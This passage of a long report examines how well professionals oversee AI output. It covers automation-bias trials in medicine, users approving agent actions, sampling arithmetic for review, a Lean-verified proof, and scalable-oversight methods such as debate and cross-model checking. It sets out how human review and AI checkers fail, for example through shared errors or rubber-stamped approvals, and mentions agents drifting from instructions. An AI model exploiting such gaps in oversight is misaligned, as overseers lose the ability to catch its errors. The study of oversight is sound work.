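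In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes keeping human overseers without assuming that they are competent or well motivated. Laux suggests safeguards that democracies already use against fallible officials, including collective decisions, limited terms and transparency. A second reviewer would help if the first was careless, but would help much less if both relied on the same incomplete information, as in Utah's pilot.

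Green's proposal is also hard to apply to professionals in practice. A public benefits agency might seek approval for one algorithm that it will use for ten years, but a law firm may change its tools several times a year and has no electorate to consult. The proposal's requirement for evidence is easier to apply. Before relying on its lawyers' review, a firm could test whether they catch planted errors, and a licensing body could ask to see the results.

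Green was writing about employees who oversee government algorithms. Licensed professionals usually have years of training and could lose their licence over a serious mistake, which might make them better overseers than those employees. It also makes them more convenient to blame, so an institution that relies on their review should have to show that the review works.

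## Whether trained professionals catch AI errors

A rule that relies on human review assumes that a competent reviewer will notice when the AI is wrong. Between June and August 2025, researchers tested this assumption on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. No licensing body described so far requires as much AI training.

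*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in which each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional resources and a ChatGPT (GPT-4o) recommendation for each case. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9 percent for physicians with unaltered recommendations and 73.3 percent for those whose recommendations included errors. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

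These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the sound cases, it diagnosed about 62 percent of the flawed ones correctly. But that is not a detection rate (the share of errors that reviewers found). NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians probably got a flawed case right because they never saw the bad advice.

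Everyone in the trial had taken the course, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done much worse. The comparison group also had sound AI advice, so part of the gap may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled. Still, the result gives regulators reason to doubt that a course of this length would make review dependable.

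### Later trials and clinical records

Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with an untrained group, but other studies have compared bad AI advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Their decisions improved greatly with correct AI support, but were significantly less accurate with incorrect support than without AI.

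*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a less certain result from a randomised simulation in which the AI suggested diagnoses while the physician was still talking to the patient. Physicians' answers matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 56.9 percent of the cases at risk. When the software hid its suggestions, physicians still reached the same wrong answer 40.4 percent of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some apparent automation bias may therefore come from difficult cases that mislead both the physician and the AI. This is still a problem for regulators, because a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the AI can't correct them.

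The error rates in these studies depend heavily on which cases are counted. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. Each estimate put the sample above or below a 25 percent threshold. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Those 38 cases give an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the rate would be higher if it counted only cases in which an expert was right and the AI contradicted them. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

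*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan primary care clinics that used an AI system between July and September 2024. The panel found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. Clinicians therefore kept out at most 48, or 42 percent. That figure may overstate how well they caught errors, because they left their notes unchanged after getting the AI's advice in 62 percent of all encounters, and a clinician who ignores the tool also keeps its errors out of the record. The system also helped clinicians remove all the risk from their own initial notes in 118 encounters.

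Professionals also reject good advice. In the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had issued a red alert about a clinician's plan. The panel considered about 92 percent of the AI's outputs safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5 percent of them, and the panel judged 71.6 percent of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Sánchez describes another trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Reviewers have to tell good advice from bad, because general suspicion of AI would help them catch more errors but also lead them to reject sound work.

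### Whether experience protects

A mammography experiment from 2023, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, is still the best-known test of expertise. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

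| Readers | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to reject it, but they still got most of those cases wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because its suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, much more often than those of real screening systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

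Most newer studies find that expertise helps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging decisions, residents with more training had about one-tenth the odds of automation bias of residents with less. But the study involved only about 20 residents, who read written descriptions instead of images. Outside medicine, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, received AI advice that contradicted it, and could then change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so training may not explain the gap.

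These experiments all tested wrong advice. An AI system can also leave something out, as the contract tool did when it overlooked the hospital's right to return a scanner. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent with the AI. They were qualified and doing their usual kind of work, but the missing prompts seem to have made them less likely to see cancers they could otherwise find. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

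Neither result means that AI makes breast screening worse. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, also described by Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two readers. It also cut the reading workload by 44 percent, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. If the AI finds enough cancers that people would have missed, patients can benefit even when the readers catch few of its errors. But the benefit then depends on how good the system is, and a hospital can't claim that its readers catch the system's errors without testing that separately.

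### Warnings, explanations and forced delay

The easiest remedy is to warn people. Most of the trainee general practitioners interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* already knew that language models can produce false information, often from personal experience. One said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Yet three participants said an AI answer had nearly swayed them, and some thought that younger or less experienced doctors were more at risk. Many of these doctors evidently already have the awareness of automation bias that the EU's AI Act calls on system designers to support.

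Effort seems to matter more than awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A professional firm could act on the finding about extra work immediately. If accepting an agent's calendar entry takes one click and changing it means filling in a form, the software encourages lawyers to accept it.

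Explanations often don't make an AI system's answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A radiologist can look directly at a suspicious spot that an AI system has marked on a scan, but a physician who is given a fluent argument for a diagnosis may have to work through the case again to test it. In law, a page reference makes it quick to check a quotation, but no explanation makes it quick to check for omissions.

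Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. The software might withhold its answer until the user has committed to one, or ask the user why its suggestion could be wrong. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions, and in single decisions they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations. The FRC suggests that auditors write a separate list of risks, which would work similarly if they wrote it before seeing the AI's list.

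Measures that force people to think before accepting an AI's recommendation have also failed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. None of the three forcing measures reduced bias from the AI's recommendations, and they worked particularly badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the measures that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. A hospital that imposed a delay on every alert should expect staff to look for ways around it, so it would make more sense to save the delay for decisions where a mistake could do serious harm.

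### Lawyers, auditors and engineers

Nearly all of this evidence is about medicine. Very few experiments have studied lawyers reviewing AI work, and apparently no published experiment has measured how many AI errors planted in an audit file or a structural design a qualified auditor or engineer finds. The large UK audit firms are unlikely to have unpublished figures either, because they weren't measuring their tools' effect on audit quality.

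There is plenty of evidence that lawyers miss AI errors, but little on how often. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year. Like Damien Charlotin's database, this count omits errors that lawyers caught before filing, so it can't give a detection rate. The randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues measured hallucinations in law students' finished work, but not how many the students had found and removed.

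In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said that misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to spot than fake citations. One had used the AI products in Westlaw and LexisNexis and found that they often cited real cases for principles the cases didn't support. The defender gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might describe a split among the state's courts and cite a case that doesn't support that claim, and a lawyer would have to read the case to find the error. The Stanford study of legal research tools also found errors of this kind.

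Reviewers in these professions, like those in the medical studies, probably do worst when an answer is plausible and checking it takes about as much work as producing it. Legal arguments fit that description better than beam calculations do. An engineer can check a beam calculation quickly by comparing the total load with the forces at the supports, and this test doesn't depend on resisting the agent's suggestion. How many engineers run this test on an agent's work is unknown.

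### Whether the skill fades

A reviewer who is good at finding errors today may lose that skill. Deskilling, the loss of unaided skill through reliance on a tool, has been a worry in medicine for years, but direct evidence only arrived in 2025, from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Endoscopists there had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling.

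| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the second period | While they used AI on other patients | After the trial had taken the AI away |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
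| Detection rate without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was significant |

The Polish result is worrying because endoscopists who find fewer adenomas have more patients who later develop bowel cancer. The drop in detection persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they had no comparison group that never used AI. Sánchez notes that the patients, the season or general trends at the centres may have changed between the two periods. The endoscopists might also have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the rest even if no endoscopist had lost skill.

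Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both findings could be true. The Polish endoscopists were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may be temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians had never relied much on the AI, since they detected no more polyps with it than without it. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm. Small growths accounted for much of the increase in detection with AI in an earlier Italian-led trial, so endoscopists may also be more likely to miss them if their skills decline.

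For experienced endoscopists, the Norwegian figures are hard to reconcile with a lasting drop as large as the Polish one, but don't exclude a smaller drop. The results for the inexperienced group are harder to interpret because its members were still learning and some did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. In a study of only six people, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found that endoscopists trained with AI did better afterwards than those trained conventionally.

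Deskilling is a reasonable worry, but nobody has established that it happens, even in colonoscopy. There is no direct evidence either way for auditors who may learn their trade from samples an AI has chosen, and a three-month study couldn't show how their skills would be affected ten years later.

### How people supervise agents

Studies of diagnosis test how well people judge an answer. Supervising an agent also means deciding which actions to allow and when to step in, and most of the data on this comes from programmers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In its usual setting at the start of 2026, the agent asked permission before each action, but users could switch the prompts off.

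Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the work that follows a user's instruction), compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times.

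New users interrupt the agent in 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. On this reading, new users check each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the rate nearly doubles but experienced users still leave 91 percent of turns uninterrupted.

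Reducing the number of approvals would be a clear loss only if approvals had been catching errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of this. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

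Utah's prescription reviewers have not had a seeded-error test like this one, and the result was very poor. The testers were working in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk, so they may have been less careful than a professional with a client. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, a change that makes its product easier to sell. But the pattern is similar in its ordinary usage data, where users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task.

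People seem to pay more attention to a plan than to the sixtieth request to run a command, and a professional's knowledge is most useful when reviewing a plan. Suppose one lawyer approves 60 separate steps by a discovery agent, almost without reading them. Another reads the agent's plan, notices that it covers only the client's email, and tells the agent to include text messages. The second lawyer supervised better with one approval. A firm that followed the Alabama State Bar's advice to put a human checkpoint before every action could end up with the first kind of supervision, despite having a record of every approval.

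These findings don't prove that experienced users supervise well. A rejected plan may contain no error, since the user may want something else. In Anthropic's classification of the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32 percent, but 17 percent were because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. Nobody counted the errors that users let through. The experienced group also leaves out everyone who tried the agent and gave up, perhaps because they trusted it less.

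Interrupting an agent works best when its actions are easy to undo, as they often are with code. Anthropic judged that only 0.8 percent of the actions it sampled from other companies' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The overnight discovery agent's email to the client is also irreversible, so it still needs approval beforehand. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

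### What training has been shown to improve

Long training in a field seems to help people resist bad advice, although the very experienced radiologists were still far from reliable. Expertise also helps people complete tasks with an agent. Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject, but the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. Success meant finishing the task with some evidence that the result worked, such as passing tests, so the finding doesn't show that experts caught more of the agent's mistakes.

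The case for short courses in AI is weaker, though they may help people benefit from a tool when its advice is good. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan who all received AI training and then worked with or without a language model. Like the trial with planted errors, it had no untrained group, so it can measure the model's effect on trained physicians but not the effect of the training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before working through cases with a chatbot. Afterwards, they still couldn't reliably tell when the AI had helped them and when it had misled them.

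None of these studies randomly assigned some professionals to AI training and then compared how many planted errors the trained and untrained groups caught. A licensing body could run such a trial without much difficulty. It could give a random half of a group of volunteers a course that includes practice finding planted errors, with immediate feedback, then test everyone six months later on work from their own field. Until someone runs such a trial, a regulator that requires AI training can reasonably expect professionals to know more about the tools, but has no good evidence that they will catch more of the tools' errors.

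## When a professional can no longer check the output

In most of those experiments, reviewers had enough time and training to judge each answer, and many still followed bad advice. Agents also produce work that a professional can't properly check.

A physician who approves AI prescription renewals could judge any one of them, but may have hundreds to review in a day. A divorce lawyer has time to read the two pages on the tax treatment of a foreign pension that an agent has added to a settlement, but doesn't know enough tax law to tell whether they are right. Another lawyer's agent recommends that a client reject an offer of $400,000 and go to trial, and nobody will know the result for two years.

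More physicians would solve the problem with the renewals, and a pensions specialist could check the two pages. Professional rules have long required people to get help with work outside their competence or decline it. But some AI work is now beyond what any specialist can check, and even with more staff or expertise, nobody can know today what a jury will decide in two years.

### More outputs than hours

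If an agent produces 200 outputs a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 50 hours, more than six people can do in an eight-hour day. One person would have less than two and a half minutes for each. This is a good argument for the California bar's decision to drop a proposed duty to verify every output.

The usual alternative is to check a random sample. If a share *p* of the outputs contain errors, the chance that a sample of *n* outputs contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is at most 5 percent, a reviewer who finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a sample size of about 3/*p*, which is the rule of three applied earlier to Utah's renewals and to the auditors' contract tool. To show that the error rate is below 1 percent, the reviewer needs to check about 300 outputs and find no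 errors.

That assumes the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer notices only a share *s* of them, the chance that an output contains an error the reviewer finds is *p* × *s*, so the sample has to grow to about 3/(*p* × *s*). With a detection rate of 60 percent, the reviewer has to check 500 outputs instead of 300.

| Error rate to rule out | Sample if the reviewer finds every error | Sample if the reviewer finds 60% | Review time for the larger sample |
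|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 100 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 500 | 125 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1,250 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 50,000 | 12,500 hours |

The agent produces 4,000 outputs over 20 working days. Reviewing all of them would take 1,000 hours. Reviewing 500 would take 125 hours, which is still most of one person's working month.

The detection rate matters as much as the error rate, and few firms know theirs. If a firm's reviewers caught only 13.6 percent of errors, the same share of dangerous commands that the paid testers refused, the firm would need a clean sample of about 2,200 outputs to rule out a 1 percent error rate. A clean sample of 300 would show only that the error rate was below about 7 percent. A seeded-error test would give the firm a detection rate to use in the formula. Without that rate, the firm can't tell what error rate a clean sample rules out.

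The formula also applies only when the reviewer finds no errors. One error in a sample of 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6 percent, even if the reviewer catches every error in the sample. The firm can't then correct that error as a one-off and still claim a rate below 1 percent.

### Errors that a sample misses

Checking a sample puts a limit on the average error rate, but that isn't enough if a single error can kill someone. Suppose one prescription renewal in 10,000 would cause a fatal drug interaction. At 200 renewals a day, over 250 working days, the system would issue about five fatal renewals a year. A sample of 300 has about a 3 percent chance of including one, and ruling out a rate that low would take 30,000 reviews by a physician who never missed anything. It would take far less work to identify the dangerous combinations in advance and stop the software from renewing them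 without a physician.

Errors that share a cause are also easy to miss. A tired paralegal might miscount an occasional deadline, but an agent with an out-of-date rule will miscount every deadline the rule governs. Suppose an agent calculates 4,000 deadlines in a month, including eight for a county court that has just changed how it counts days, and gets all eight wrong. Its error rate is 0.2 percent, within a 1 percent limit, and a random sample of 300 has a better than even chance of including none of the eight. Checking two or three deadlines from each court would be a better use of the same hours, but only if somebody realises that the errors depend on the court.

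Even a complete review won't reveal an error that the reviewer shares. If the agent's deadlines don't reflect the county court's new rule, a lawyer who hasn't heard of the rule could review all 4,000 without finding the mistake. The firm also has to start sampling again whenever the vendor replaces the model.

### What happened when output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers estimate that AI caused somewhere between a 1.5-fold increase and the full doubling.

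The number of pull requests at the company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, a rough sign that somebody had thought about the change, fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Automated reviewers did more of the reviewing, and by the end they covered 84 percent of pull requests.

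Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues regard the figure as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and one could even conclude that the missing human review had never been worth much.

Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault fairly soon and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Counting reversions therefore misses defects that nobody has found, service failures that someone fixed in another way, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, and the data don't make clear whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. A law firm that doubled its output and withdrew no more filings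 than before would have similar evidence that few of its mistakes had caused problems quickly, but it still couldn't tell which objections its lawyers had failed to raise.

After allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change, He and colleagues found that AI-written code at this company was about as likely as other code to get a human review, and it drew slightly more comments. In a larger survey of 224 organisations, reported in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the rate of human review was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others, but the gap disappeared once the results were weighted by contributor. The review rate was lowest, below 30 percent, for people classed as "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once. The amount of code one person submits may affect review more than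 whether AI wrote it.

Many developers now use AI to decide where to look when reviewing code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of respondents had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, 25 percent to choose which changes deserved attention, and 13 percent to choose between pull requests. This makes sense when there is too much to read, but as with the auditors' contract tool, nobody looks closely at whatever the AI ranks as unimportant.

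### A proof that nobody has read

Output that is too long for a person to read can still be checked if a computer can do the checking. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours each working day would need more than two years to read it. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), there is no paper for people to read because written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

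A day later, the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the four things they had confirmed:

1. The formal statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
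3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Each step of the proof is valid, according to several checking programs written by different people in different programming languages.

The variety of checkers matters because any checker can have bugs, but a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's core and in other proof checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had also just finished a formally verified checker.

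Computers can do all of these four checks except the first, which can easily go wrong for a less famous theorem. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists Lean files that an AI system generated from mathematical papers and that compiled without stating the intended theorem. One defined the central concept as "true". Another took a theorem saying that two conditions are equivalent and formalised only that one implies the other. According to *FaithSieve* (2026), automatic translation into Lean may also drop an assumption, reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion. The computer will accept any of these errors because it checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant.

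A mathematician can trust this proof without following it, but someone still has to read the statement it proves and know whether it is the right one. That takes expertise, though much less time than reading the proof. A valid proof can prove the wrong statement, just as the beam calculations for the archive building were correct but used the wrong load.

A professional may also need to understand why an answer is right. Torres notes that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain why the statement is true. American medical boards expect a physician to be able to explain a decision that AI influenced, and North Carolina expects an engineer to answer questions about the design. Both would struggle to meet these expectations with a certified answer that nobody understands, at least under the present rules.

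### Work with nothing to check it against

Most legal strategy has no equivalent of the formal statement. The lawyer whose agent recommends rejecting the $400,000 offer can't write down a condition that good advice must satisfy and have a computer test it. Doctors can often verify a diagnosis eventually. A biopsy, for example, can settle within days whether a lump is cancerous. But they may never be able to check a decision about whether an elderly patient with a slow-growing tumour should have surgery, because nobody will see what the other choice would have led to.

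AI is also weaker at this kind of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Recurring faults included poor judgement about what is publishable and a tendency to drift from the instructions.

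METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found something similar in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the work of the research group Epoch AI, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

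One plausible reason for the gap is that developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and works best when a computer can tell which answers succeeded. Work that is easy for a professional to check is therefore also easier to train a model to do well. If this explanation is right, professionals should expect more errors in the work they find hardest to review. Most of this evidence comes from AI research, though, and may not fully apply to law or medicine.

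The outcome of a single case is weak evidence of whether the agent's advice was good. Suppose the agent estimated a 70 percent chance of winning $800,000 at trial. That is worth $560,000 on average before costs, so rejecting a $400,000 settlement offer could be sound advice. If the client then loses, the advice may still have been good, because a client with a 70 percent chance loses three times in ten. To tell whether the cases the agent rates at 70 percent are really closer to 50, the firm would need about forty of them to finish trial. It would expect 28 wins if the true rate were 70 percent and 20 if it were 50. The vendor will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

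On the day, the lawyer can check the material behind the recommendation. They can read the main cases, compare the damages figure with the client's records, and see how much the estimate changes if the weakest witness is left out, much as an actuary tests an unfamiliar model. Writing down the estimate before the trial takes little effort, and without that record the firm cannot find out how good the agent's estimates were.

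### Using AI to check AI

Researchers have been working for years on scalable oversight, which means methods that let people judge AI work they couldn't reliably assess unaided. The scanner contract whose return clause the audit tool missed can illustrate how the main methods would work.

After the tool classifies the contract as low-risk, the auditor could give the contract and the classification to a second model and ask it for specific objections, each with a clause number. If it objects that clause 14 allows returns, the auditor can read that clause in a minute instead of reading forty pages. But if the second model also overlooks the clause, the auditor gets a clean report and has no reason to look further.

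In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers. One argues that the company could record the income on delivery, and the other argues that it could not. They respond to each other's arguments over several rounds, and the auditor then decides which is right. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains, the hope is that the exchange brings out information that helps a weaker judge assess a stronger model's answer. The auditor might never have found the return clause, but the copy arguing against recording the income on delivery would have good reason to cite it.

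The auditor could also have a second model classify all the contracts again without seeing the first result, and review only the contracts on which the two disagree. If each model gets 10 percent of contracts wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1 percent, and the auditor will see all the other errors. If they make the same mistakes, they will never disagree, and the auditor will miss all 10 percent.

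Debate has the most extensive recent evidence from human judges. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. By design, about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Others talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which might be wrong.

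| What the judges had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a majority vote among judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with debate were statistically significant, but the change with the adviser was not. Guessing would get half the answers right, and a single judge who had read a debate did not do much better than that. Even the best method left a third of the answers wrong. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the adviser group, so some of its gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. The judges were members of the public, not professionals judging work in their own field. In some earlier experiments the paper describes, debate did better when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. An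 auditor with no time to read 200 contracts is in a similar position, and can look up any clause a debater quotes.

In the pooled debate and deliberation groups, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent overall. A firm could therefore send less confident judgements to a specialist.

The comparison with a single adviser is open to a serious objection, because an adviser told to argue for an assigned answer, true or false, is much less helpful than an ordinary AI system asked for its best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used the ordinary system as its comparison in two studies with human judges, and none of the forms of help it tested gave an overall advantage over simply consulting a strong model. Its researchers knew of no public test with human judges and a leading model in which any such method had done better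 than consulting the model. Carro and colleagues don't answer the objection, because their adviser also argued for an assigned side. Nobody seems to have shown that a debate helps a professional more than asking a good model and then checking what it says.

Replacing the human judge with an AI one produces inconsistent results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, after a debate, AI judges given human-like personas were right about 78.5 percent of claims about COVID-19, compared with about 70.1 percent for people. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. When all the judges were copies of one model, they tended to conform, and minority judges with the right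 answer were more likely to abandon it than those with the wrong answer were to correct it. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from different models, from 58 to 64 percent. A firm that wants a second opinion from AI should therefore get it from a different developer's model, though models from different developers can still make the same mistake.

Whatever method a firm chooses, the firm will need to retest it as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier research on four kinds of oversight game, including debate. In all four, the overseer's success rate fell as the system being overseen grew stronger.

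### What agents report about their own work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives professionals good reason to read more than an agent's summary, though those with too much to read will be tempted to stop there. Owen and Bye's organisation, Epoch AI, asked two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method of training AI models that would match one in a recent paper they had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. At similar running times, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

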